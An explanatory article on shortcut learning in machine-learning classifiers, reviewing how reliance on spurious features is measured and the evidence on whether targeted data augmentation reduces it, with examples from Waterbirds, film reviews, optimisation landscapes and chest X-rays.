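# Does data augmentation reduce shortcut learning? The evidence, and why small effects are hard to tell from noise

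## What is shortcut learning, and how is reliance on a shortcut measured?

Shortcut learning is a common fault in which a machine-learning model relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in its training data, then fails when the two no longer occur together. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a popular test case called Waterbirds, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, pelican or mallard, or a landbird. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background doesn't help predict the label.

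The bird is the core feature, because it predicts the label both in training and in use. The background is the spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label only in training. Which feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of classifying the same birds by habitat, where the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one.

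A group is one combination of label and spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The groups differ greatly in size, with only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showing a waterbird on land.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a network's weights to minimise the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. It does nothing specific to prevent shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on Waterbirds this way. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

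### Why ordinary training picks up the shortcut

A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training pictures, so minimizing the average loss puts little pressure on a network to learn anything else. That loss is $\sum_g p_g L_g$, where $L_g$ is the average loss within group $g$ and $p_g$ is the group's share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 1.2%, so a network that got every one of them wrong would lose just over one percentage point of average training accuracy. The background also appears nowhere in the formula, as *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) points out, so a right answer counts the same whether the network used the bird's beak or the lake behind it.

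Large networks, however, have enough weights to fit the exceptions one by one. After ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues' network classified the training pictures in every group perfectly. This left the loss close to zero, with almost nothing to correct, although whatever the network had learned from those 56 pictures carried over poorly to new ones. When the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, ordinary training could no longer fit everything, and it fit the rare cases poorly. Accuracy in the worst group fell to 35.7% on the training pictures and 21.3% on the test pictures, while average test accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%.

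Still, the bird predicts the label better than the background does, so predictiveness cannot be the whole explanation. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, attribute the rest to availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. They made artificial data with two features, a core one that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut that was equally or less predictive. Then they amplified the shortcut's signal in the input. Averaged over ten runs, their networks followed the more available feature when the two were equally predictive, and with enough amplification they followed it even when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

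The same researchers also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on pictures from Waterbirds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background more predictive step by step. Accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell where they disagreed, and both shifts were far larger than a statistically optimal classifier would show. Shrinking the visible background or removing its colour improved accuracy on the conflicting pictures. The background fills most of a photograph, which may be much of why it is so easy for a network to use.

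### Four measures of reliance

Shortcut reliance is how much a model's predictions change when the spurious feature changes and the core feature does not. Most published figures estimate it indirectly from accuracy. An invented example shows how much the estimate depends on which accuracy is used. Suppose a bird classifier is tested on 1,000 pictures, and the background matches the bird in 900 of them.

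| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 192 | 96% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Average accuracy is 95% even though accuracy on the worst group is 60%, because the two groups with mismatched backgrounds make up only a tenth of the total.

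The oldest measure of reliance on a shortcut is the drop in accuracy between in-distribution test data, which share the training data's correlations, and out-of-distribution test data, which do not. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used a toy problem to show why the out-of-distribution test is necessary. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did extremely well on new images with the same layout, but it could have been using at least three different cues: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. When the researchers moved the objects around, accuracy fell to chance because the network had learned to use position.

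The size of the drop depends on the test set as well as the model. With four groups of equal size, the classifier in the table would score 81%, a drop of 14 points. On mismatched pictures alone, half from each mismatched group, it would score 65%, a drop of 30 points. The drop also doesn't show what caused it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. New hospitals could differ in many ways, and it took further work to find that the model had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and was relying on differences in how common pneumonia was at each one.

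Most work on Waterbirds reports worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any single group. It does not vary with the mix of groups in the test set, and it shows where the shortcut causes the most harm. However, someone has to know the shortcut and label every test example for it. The measure is also noisy when groups are small. With 50 pictures in the worst group, as in the table, the standard error from the choice of pictures alone is about seven points. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their test set partly for this reason. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers and their visual cues, also reports accuracy on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, to check that a gain on the hard groups has not lowered accuracy on the easy ones.

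A model can score poorly on its worst group for reasons other than a shortcut. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue that a benchmark's behaviour depends on how often the label and spurious feature occur together, how easily a model learns the spurious feature, and how easily it learns the intended one. They trained one model normally and another with the rare groups weighted up, which penalises use of the shortcut, then compared how well each predicted the worst group's labels. The second model did clearly better on Waterbirds (a log ratio of 1.32). It did worse on NICO++, another image benchmark (−0.47), even though the best of 22 methods reached a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8% there. NICO++ is hard for reasons other than the shortcut, which may partly explain why the best methods differ between benchmarks.

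Another approach is to put conflicting cues in one image and record which one the prediction follows. The best-known images combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The usual score is the shape bias, $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ counts predictions that match the shape and $n_t$ those that match the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found several faults in this method. A model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The test also considers only a short list of labels. For a range of standard convolutional networks, average accuracy on these images was 20% for shape and 30% for texture with the short list, but 4% and 21% with every label the networks had learned. The shape bias calculated from those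 averages is 0.40 with the short list and 0.16 with all the labels. Many of the images are also poor, since people who tried to name the texture often disagreed.

Even with better images, forcing a network to choose between shape and texture doesn't directly measure how much it relies on each in ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also note that the standard test images spread texture over the whole frame, including the background, so texture may win simply because it is more prominent. They instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that such networks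 rely mainly on texture, although some of the lost accuracy may be due to shuffled photographs being unlike anything in the training data. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) also distinguishes which cue dominates when two conflict from how much everyday recognition depends on each.

Natural conflicts are easier to find in text. The method in *UNMASK* (2026) collects training examples that contain a surface cue but have a different correct label from the one the cue usually goes with. It then compares how often a classifier predicts the cue's usual label on these examples and on examples without the cue. If a cue passes this screen, the method tests it more strictly by editing the text itself.

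The flip rate is the share of predictions that change when only the shortcut is edited. Of the four measures, it is the closest to the definition of reliance. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, measured it on photographs of ships. They tinted the hulls red or blue so that the tint matched the label in 90% of the training images, while the real evidence was in the superstructure above the hull. After ordinary training, switching the tint changed the prediction for 39% of the images that the network had classified correctly. For a watermark too small for the network to learn, the figure was 8%.

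Across 35 combinations of shortcut, training method and seed, worst-group accuracy was lower when the flip rate was higher, with a correlation of −0.97. This agreement is partly nearly automatic, because with only two labels, a correct prediction that flips becomes an error, and if the original tint matched the label, the edited picture belongs to one of the mismatched groups. The result still supports using worst-group accuracy as a stand-in for shortcut reliance when researchers have planted the shortcut themselves, as in Waterbirds. It is weaker evidence for natural data, where, as Mohammad and Younis observe, accuracy in a rare group can rise through memorisation or better calibration without any change in reliance.

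Traces left by editing an image can inflate the flip rate. When Mohammad and Younis replaced parts of one ship with parts from a ship of another type, the average effect on the prediction was 0.18. Replacing them with parts from a ship of the same type, which should not change the label, produced about two-thirds of that effect, so the corrected effect was 0.06. Without such a control, a flip rate can mostly reflect editing artifacts. A classifier can also be sensitive to a feature without relying on it when features conflict. On real ship types, about 46% of the classifier's corrected sensitivity was to the hull. Yet when a ship was given the hull of another type, the classifier predicted the superstructure's type 73% of the time, the new hull's type 4.8% of the time, and a third type in the remaining cases.

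### Augmentation, runs and seeds

Data augmentation means altering training examples, or making new ones from old ones, to give a network more varied training data without collecting more. Jiang and colleagues list rotation, cropping and added noise among the usual techniques. These are examples of ordinary augmentation, which isn't aimed at any particular shortcut. Cropping a Waterbirds picture of a gull in front of the sea, for example, usually leaves both the gull and the sea in the picture, so the shortcut remains. Targeted augmentation is designed to break the link between one known shortcut and the label, for example by pasting every bird onto land and water backgrounds at random. Sagawa and colleagues used neither kind, so their 60.0% is the result of ordinary training without augmentation.

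A run is one complete training of a model. It involves random choices: the starting values of any new weights, the order of the examples and, with augmentation, how each example is altered. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Changing only the seed produces a somewhat different network with a somewhat different score, so researchers train several. Hermann and colleagues averaged ten runs in their artificial experiments, while Mohammad and Younis used three seeds for each method. *Inference Dynamics* computes its metrics for each seed before combining the results, which matters for worst-group accuracy because the worst group may differ between runs.

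Suppose three runs with augmentation average 63% accuracy in the worst group and three runs without it average 60%. The gain could be chance, and even a real gain would not show that augmentation had reduced reliance on the background. A hundred runs of each kind might establish that the gain is real, but the networks may simply have become better at recognising birds while using the background as much as before. Even with a perfect measure of reliance, a difference between two groups of three networks could be due to the random seeds.

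## How can data augmentation stop a model from using a shortcut?

In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label only because of how Sagawa and colleagues paired birds with backgrounds. If they had chosen each bird's background at random, it would not predict the label. Targeted augmentation is meant to remove the correlation between background and label afterwards, by editing existing images.

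### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. The country where a photographer works influences both the animal and the landscape behind it, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. In causal inference, an intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Moving cows and camels into deserts and pastures at random would be an intervention on the landscape, and the landscape would then no longer predict the animal. That is rarely practical, but randomly changing the colours of the photographs may have some of the same effect.

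How much depends on the edit. Suppose a process $f$ turns the features of the surroundings, $h_d$, and the features of the animal, $h_y$, into a picture. An edit simulates an intervention if

$$\mathrm{aug}(f(h_d,h_y)) = f(\mathrm{do}(h_d),h_y),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(h_d)$ stands for surroundings set at random. In words, editing the picture has the same result as changing the surroundings before taking it. The animal is the same on both sides of the equation, so the label stays correct. Pasting a cut-out bird onto a random background nearly satisfies this, apart from details such as lighting, reflections and the edges of the cut-out.

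Randomising the background in this way leaves it visible but uninformative, and the network has to find the right answer across many backgrounds. Another option is to remove the background, for example by painting it grey. But a network trained only on grey backgrounds hasn't learned to ignore real ones, so someone may have to grey them out when the network is in use as well. Ilse and colleagues add that methods which set such features to a fixed value must first infer them for each image, and seem to perform worse than random changes.

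Another approach is to keep the original pictures and add the missing combinations of label and shortcut. In the Waterbirds training set, it would take roughly 1,000 new pictures of waterbirds on land to match the number of waterbirds on water. With fewer, some of the correlation would remain.

In text, people can write the missing combinations by hand. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) discusses film reviews that editors rewrote to reverse the sentiment while changing as little else as possible. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as one of the most negative words. The rewritten reviews keep the word but have the opposite sentiment, so it no longer predicts the label when the two sets are combined. The editors change the core feature and the label but leave the shortcut alone. *On Counterfactual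 Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) shows that intervening on either the core feature or the features confounded with it makes the core feature independent of the others. Its method intervenes on the core feature because then only one feature needs editing, however many shortcuts there are.

### A linear example

A small calculation shows how strong an alteration has to be. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is $y$ plus noise of variance 1, and the shortcut is $y$ plus independent noise of variance 0.25. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts +1 if the total is positive. The best weights are inversely proportional to the noise variances: 1 for the core feature and 4 for the shortcut. The classifier therefore relies mainly on the shortcut because it is less noisy. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations,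 and Confounders* lists this difference in noise among the reasons why models learn shortcuts.

Now suppose augmentation adds fresh noise of variance $t$ to the shortcut in every training example. The core feature keeps its weight of 1, and the shortcut's weight falls to $w = 1/(0.25+t)$. The test data are unaltered. When $y$ is +1, the total has mean $1+w$ and variance $1+0.25w^2$, so the accuracy is

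$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+0.25w^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the correlation is reversed in the test data, the shortcut is $-y$ plus noise, and $1+w$ in the formula becomes $1-w$.

| Noise added in training ($t$) | Weight on shortcut ($w$) | Accuracy, correlation intact | Accuracy, correlation reversed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 99% | 9% | 90% |
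| 0.75 | 1 | 96% | 50% | 46% |
| 3.75 | 0.25 | 89% | 77% | 12% |
| Shortcut ignored | 0 | 84% | 84% | 0% |

The flip rate here is how often reversing the shortcut changes the model's prediction. It equals the difference between the two accuracies, because the reversal can only push the total away from the right answer.

The shortcut is informative here as long as the correlation holds, so augmentation that reduces its weight also lowers in-distribution accuracy, from 99% to 84% if the classifier ignores the shortcut completely. Anyone who tested only on data like the training data would conclude that the augmentation had made the model worse.

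Weak augmentation also leaves the model relying heavily on the shortcut. Adding noise with a variance of 0.75, three times that of the shortcut's own noise, cuts the shortcut's weight to a quarter, but reversing the shortcut still changes nearly half of the predictions. Reducing the weight to 0.1 would take noise with a variance of 9.75, and no finite amount would reduce it to zero. Real networks may need even stronger augmentation. The weights in this example depend only on how well each feature predicts the label, but Hermann and colleagues found that networks also favour features that are easy to extract, and noise does not necessarily make a background hard to extract.

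Kaushik and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real text. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on film reviews. It reached 87.8% accuracy on other film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews. When they put noise in place of the words that people had not marked as conveying sentiment, accuracy fell by about 10% on film reviews and rose by 1.5% on Yelp reviews. The gain was much smaller than the loss, perhaps because many of the unmarked words were useful.

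### Conditions for success

Augmentation has to alter the shortcut, preferably all of it. A background has colours, textures and shapes, so changing only the colours leaves the model other cues to use. Ilse and colleagues tested this in a simulation with five shortcut features and five core features, repeated 50 times. Adding noise to all five shortcut features gave the same error as training on the core features alone. When the noise also affected core features, the error rose, but it was still lower than with ordinary training as long as at least three shortcut features received noise.

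Augmentation also has to reach enough of the examples. In the linear example, adding noise of variance 3.75 to one training example in five has the same effect on the weights as adding noise of variance 0.75 to all of them, so accuracy with the correlation reversed is 50% instead of 77%. Replacing the shortcut with a random value works better than adding noise to it, but replacing it in half of the examples still leaves a weight of 0.5 on the shortcut, with accuracies of 93% and 69%. The weight falls to zero only when the shortcut is replaced in every example.

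Sometimes the data contain too few examples of the missing combinations to learn how to generate them well. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, selected chest X-rays so that fluid around the lungs was correlated with the patient's sex, trained image generators on this biased set, and used them to produce the opposite combinations. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 50%. Without the correlation, the AUC was 91.4%. When the correlation held for 95% of patients, the AUC was 81.8%, and six versions of the augmentation raised it to between 82.2% and 84.3%, averaged over three seeds. When the correlation held for every patient, the AUC was 50.3%, and newly generated images raised it to at most 51.8%. A generator that has never seen a healthy patient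 of one sex or a diseased patient of the other has little basis for distinguishing signs of disease from signs of sex.

Augmentation that damages the core feature pushes a model back towards the shortcut. If augmentation in the linear example added noise of variance 1 to the core feature alone, the shortcut would have eight times the core feature's weight instead of four times, and accuracy with the correlation reversed would fall from 9% to 4%. Kaushik and colleagues show mathematically that the same happens in linear models with Gaussian noise. In their experiment, replacing the words that conveyed the sentiment with noise lowered accuracy by about 11% on film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp reviews. Damage can also be hard to predict. Ilse and colleagues rotated handwritten digits through the full circle to remove a shortcut based on their angle, and average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 95.9%,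 even though an upside-down 6 looks much like a 9.

Part of a background may also be a core feature. The number of trees behind an elephant doesn't help identify it, but the habitat does, since wild elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) pasted animals from automatic wildlife cameras onto new backgrounds, trained models on the resulting images, and tested them on cameras absent from training. They scored the models with macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every species equal weight. The score rose from 30.2% to 34.7% with backgrounds from any camera, and to 36.5% with backgrounds only from cameras that had also recorded the same species, which roughly preserved the habitat.

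Editing the core feature can backfire if the edits are too narrow. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse a linear model like the one above but with several core features. If editors reverse the label and change every core feature to match, while leaving the shortcut alone, the best linear model gives the shortcut no weight. If they change only some of the core features, the unedited ones look like shortcuts, because they stay the same while the label changes. The resulting model can be worse than one trained without augmentation. With unit variances, and with the core features together as strong as the shortcut, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal, measured by the squared length of its mean.

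Joshi and He found the same problem when they trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on edits that only inserted words scored 55% on test examples where the edit changed a negation, while models trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69%. Each figure is an average over five seeds, and the gap is several times the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

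Finally, the alteration must not introduce a shortcut of its own. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) describes how this could happen if someone balanced Waterbirds with synthetic pictures. Water would no longer predict the label across the whole set, but it would still indicate a waterbird among the real pictures and would usually indicate a landbird among the synthetic ones. A network that could recognise synthetic pictures by their artifacts could learn both rules. Every picture is real in use, so the network would still treat water as a sign of a waterbird. The paper proves that adding synthetic pictures cannot make the label independent of background and source (real or synthetic) together, because the real pictures keep their correlation whatever anyone adds to them.

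To keep synthetic and real pictures apart, they train first on a balanced synthetic set and then on the real pictures. The second stage can bring the shortcut back, so they combine it with other methods for reducing bias. Another precaution is to put every picture through the same editing process, even those that end up with the same kind of background as before, so that traces of editing don't help predict the label.

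Edits can also change features other than the intended one. In the X-ray study, one type of generator modeled the association between age and disease but not which caused which. When it removed the disease from an image, it tended to make the patient look younger, which strengthened the link between age and disease while weakening the one between sex and disease. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the same problem for models that score written answers, where improving the substance of an answer may also change its style. To address this, the paper adds examples that pair both versions of the answer with an irrelevant question, so that the differences between them should no longer affect the score.

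### Proofs and their assumptions

Much of the theory of augmentation concerns overfitting instead of shortcuts. For example, *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) derives a limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. The analysis favours moderate alterations, since mild ones do little to prevent memorisation and drastic ones make the training data unrepresentative. But a small gap is not evidence that a model has avoided a shortcut. A bird classifier that looked only at backgrounds would have almost no gap, because backgrounds predict the label equally well in new pictures from the same source.

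Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) address shortcuts more directly in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*. They consider data in which a hidden factor influences both the input and the outcome, and augmentation that never changes the input's true effect on the outcome. This augmentation produces exactly the data that an intervention on the input would have produced. For linear relationships, Gaussian variables and unlimited data, they prove that it never takes the learned function further from the true causal one than ordinary training does, and that it brings the function closer only if it changes the input along its spurious features. Augmentation that misses the shortcut therefore does no harm, but it doesn't reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut either. They suggest using outcome-invariant augmentation generously.

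That advice depends on the alterations leaving the true effect unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. Ilse and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects and animals across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Average accuracy on the style left out of training was 74.9% with four kinds of colour change and 58.8% with all ten alterations on their list, including rotations and flips. They point out that rotating an animal preserves its label but removes the useful information that animals are usually upright. The proof also measures distance from the true causal function, so accuracy on data that share the training correlations can still fall, as it does in the linear example.

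Gao and colleagues prove why general alterations may not be enough. In their linear model, each camera has some useful background features, such as habitat, and some spurious ones. With few cameras, the two kinds are correlated by chance, and taking more pictures with the same cameras does not help. Let $D$ be the number of training cameras, $p$ the total number of background features, and $K$ the extra error on new cameras of a model that ignores backgrounds entirely. If $D<p$, the expected extra error of ordinary training is at least

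$$K\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right).$$

With 50 cameras and 505 background features, this lower limit is 90% of $K$. Alterations unrelated to the background have the same lower limit, and randomising the whole background gives an extra error of exactly $K$ however many cameras there are. Randomising only the spurious features shrinks the extra error roughly in proportion to $(\log D)/D$, once there are enough cameras relative to the number of useful features. These results assume unlimited pictures from each camera. In simulations with only 5,000 examples in total, alterations unrelated to the background did reduce the error, because they kept the model from memorising individual examples.

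The proofs for neural networks address shortcuts less directly. In *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) study a three-layer network and classes with two features, either of which is enough to recognize the class, like the nose and tail of an aircraft. They prove that the network learns only one of the two well with ordinary training, but learns both with augmentation that sometimes removes a feature. This suggests that if one of the features were a shortcut, the network would learn the core feature but also keep the shortcut.

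## Does augmentation work when the shortcut is known?

The proofs assume that an edit changes the shortcut but not the right answer, which is hard to verify in a photograph. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, tested augmentation on a problem where they could check this directly.

### Stretching a landscape

An optimisation algorithm looks for the lowest value of a function by trying one point after another. No algorithm is best for every function, so researchers train models to predict which will work best on a given one. Tanaka and colleagues evaluated each function at 500 points, summarised the values in 59 features, and trained a neural network to predict from these features how often one algorithm would beat another.

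Some algorithms use only the order of the heights. If three points have heights of 1, 2 and 10, the algorithm's next move depends on which is lowest, not the size of the gaps. Stretching the scale so that the heights become 1, 6 and 7 therefore doesn't affect the search, but it changes 23 of the 59 features, such as those that describe how the heights are distributed. The researchers ran two of these algorithms 148,800 times on the training landscapes and repeated every run on a stretched copy. Every pair of runs gave the same result, so the label stays correct after stretching.

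Their Rubber Ruler Test trains a model on ordinary landscapes, then randomly stretches the test landscapes and measures how well the model predicts the outcome, using $R^2$, the share of variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Stretching lowered the median score over 11 seeds from 0.85 to 0.23. A model that used only the 36 features unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 on both the original and stretched landscapes. The first model also had those 36 features, but it relied heavily on the others.

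The researchers augmented the training data with one stretched copy of each of the 2,400 landscapes. They tested the models on four kinds of stretching not used in training. Because augmentation doubles the amount of data, they also trained models on 2,400 additional unstretched landscapes. The table shows the median $R^2$ for the two algorithms that use only the order of the heights.

| Training data | Original test landscapes | Stretched test landscapes |
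|---|---|---|
| 2,400 landscapes | 0.852 | 0.245 |
| Plus 2,400 new landscapes | 0.895 | 0.229 |
| Plus 2,400 stretched copies | 0.746 | 0.582 |

Training on more ordinary landscapes improved the score on ordinary landscapes but not on stretched ones. The same pattern appeared with a second pair of algorithms, which search by order but use the heights to adjust their settings. Across both pairs, models with access to the actual heights scored at most 0.28 on stretched landscapes without augmentation, at most 0.27 when trained on twice as many ordinary landscapes, and at least 0.53 with augmentation.

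Reliance on the shortcut also fell. Stretching a landscape changed the predicted chance of winning by 0.189 on average before augmentation and by 0.086 after it. Some reliance remained, as in the linear example, perhaps because half of the training landscapes were still unstretched.

The gains in the table are large and statistically significant. Tanaka and colleagues compared 11 runs with augmentation and 11 without it, using exact Mann-Whitney tests, which compare two groups by rank. They applied a Holm correction, which makes the threshold for significance stricter when there are several comparisons.

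Such tests cover only the variation between seeds, but the result might also have differed with other test landscapes. The researchers therefore bootstrapped it, redrawing the seeds, the sampled points and the test landscapes at random 10,000 times. The gain of 0.34 in the table had a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.41. All the landscapes were variants of 24 standard functions, and when the researchers redrew those functions as well, the interval widened to between 0.15 and 0.65.

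The evidence for smaller effects was weaker. After augmentation, a model with both heights and ranks scored 0.69 on stretched landscapes, while a model with ranks alone scored 0.66. The difference was significant across seeds, but its bootstrap interval included zero (−0.01 to 0.08). In a harder task, choosing among six algorithms, ranks beat heights by 0.02 before augmentation. That difference was also significant across seeds, but its interval included zero too (−0.005 to 0.046). Even for the gap between 0.23 and 0.45 in the first experiment, the interval included zero once the researchers redrew the 24 functions.

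### What the stretched copies cost

On the original landscapes, augmentation lowered the $R^2$ of models that used the heights by 0.06 to 0.11. The loss is arguably larger, because the same number of extra algorithm runs could have been used on new landscapes. Compared with that alternative, augmentation lowered $R^2$ by 0.15 in the table.

The largest loss, 0.31, occurred with a third pair of algorithms, which use the heights themselves. The transformation changes how these algorithms behave, partly because it rescales the heights as well as stretching them. A model given only ranks cannot detect the change, so its augmented training data contained pairs of identical inputs with different correct answers. Its score on original landscapes fell from 0.63 to 0.33, while its score on stretched landscapes rose from −1.05 to 0.12, still a poor score. The heights are partly a core feature for these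 algorithms, so randomising them does more than break a shortcut.

Removing the shortcut worked better than augmentation when the shortcut was easy to isolate. For the first pair of algorithms, a model that used only ranks scored 0.66 with or without stretching. With 2,400 new landscapes, it reached 0.74, higher than any augmented model, although the researchers did not test that difference for significance. However, the rank-only model scored 0.19 lower than the height-based model on the original landscapes.

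The benefit was also limited to stretching. When Tanaka and colleagues trained on 23 of the 24 functions and tested on the one left out, every median score was negative, with or without augmentation.

### Changing the view of a chest X-ray

Medical images can't be edited this exactly, so researchers have to rely on a generator. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) used one to change the view of a chest X-ray. Most patients stand with their back to the X-ray source, but those too ill to stand are often X-rayed from the front while lying down. The view affects the whole image, and it can become a shortcut if a disease is more common in one view.

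The researchers sampled images from a public collection so that the view predicted pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). At the strongest of three levels of bias, 81% of images taken from the back showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of those taken from the front. The figures were 40% and 4% at the middle level and 18% and 10% at the weakest, so even the weakest level had some correlation.

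They doubled the training data in three ways: duplicating images from the rare combinations, applying ordinary augmentation (crops, rotations, colour changes and erased patches), and adding copies with the view switched. Then they switched the view of the test images and measured the flip rate described earlier, which is the share of predictions that changed. The table gives averages over five runs.

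| Training | Change rate, weakest bias | Middle | Strongest | AUC on real images, strongest bias | AUC on switched images, strongest bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% | 70.3% | 53.1% |
| Duplicated rare cases | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| Switched views | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 71.2% | 68.3% |

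Under the strongest bias, the switched copies reduced the change rate by 48 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was 20 points without any countermeasure and 2 points with the switched copies, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five runs of each. Under the weakest bias, there was little reliance on the shortcut to remove, and the switched copies made no clear difference.

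The five runs came from cross-validation, in which each run holds out a different fifth of the patients, so their spread reflects changes in the data as well as in the seed. In a separate experiment at the same strongest level of bias, Xing and colleagues measured a change rate of 47% for the untreated classifiers, compared with 59% in the table, which is another indication of how variable these classifiers were.

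Diagnosis of real patients improved much less than the change rate suggests. The AUC on real images was 70.3% without any countermeasure and 71.2% with switched views, with standard deviations of about 4 points, so switching views had no detectable effect on AUC. Duplicating rare cases gave the highest AUC and the smallest difference in AUC between the two views, even though it left a change rate of 47%. Ibrahim and colleagues' synthetic X-rays also raised AUC only modestly.

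Xing and colleagues made the training copies with one generator and the test copies with another, trained differently. Every generator leaves traces in its images, and a classifier trained on those images might learn to give consistent answers when it sees them. If the same generator had made the test copies, the classifier would then pass the audit while still using the view in real X-rays. Both generators use the same basic design, however, so they may share some artifacts.

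The switched images were also imperfect. In a separate evaluation, the generator nearly always produced the requested view, but a classifier found the original effusion status in only 73% of the generated images. Some of the mismatches may be classifier errors. In the rest, the edit would have damaged or added signs of disease, so a change in the prediction would be reasonable.

### Repainting backgrounds and inserting objects

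A simpler method, called inpainting, is to leave the object unchanged and repaint everything around it. Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) tried this in *MaskMedPaint* on a harder version of Waterbirds. Their 1,000 training pictures included no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. They gave an image generator 100 unlabelled pictures of the missing combinations to show it what the new backgrounds should look like, and it repainted the area around each bird.

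Accuracy on mismatched test pictures rose from 26.4% to 57.1% (95% interval: 46% to 69%), while accuracy on matched pictures stayed at about 92%. The gain is large, but guessing would score 50%, so the network was still far from recognising birds reliably on unfamiliar backgrounds. Another method, which altered the features inside a pretrained network instead of the pictures, reached 73.2%.

Each generated picture also helped much less than a real one. In a follow-up with five seeds, adding 2,500 repainted pictures helped about as much as adding 100 real pictures of the missing combinations, and adding 5,000 helped only slightly more. Jin and colleagues recommend collecting real images wherever possible.

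The results on skin lesions were less encouraging. In the training photographs, every malignant lesion appeared beside a ruler and no benign lesion did. Repainting raised accuracy on test photographs that broke this pattern from 14.6% to 34.4%, but lowered it on those that followed the pattern from 93.0% to 74.6%. The test set contained equal numbers of both, so overall accuracy only rose from 53.8% to 54.5%. The network relied less on rulers without becoming noticeably better at recognising cancer. One reason may be that many edits failed to change whether a ruler was present. The generator added rulers to only 39% of the benign lesions and removed them from only 47% of the malignant ones.

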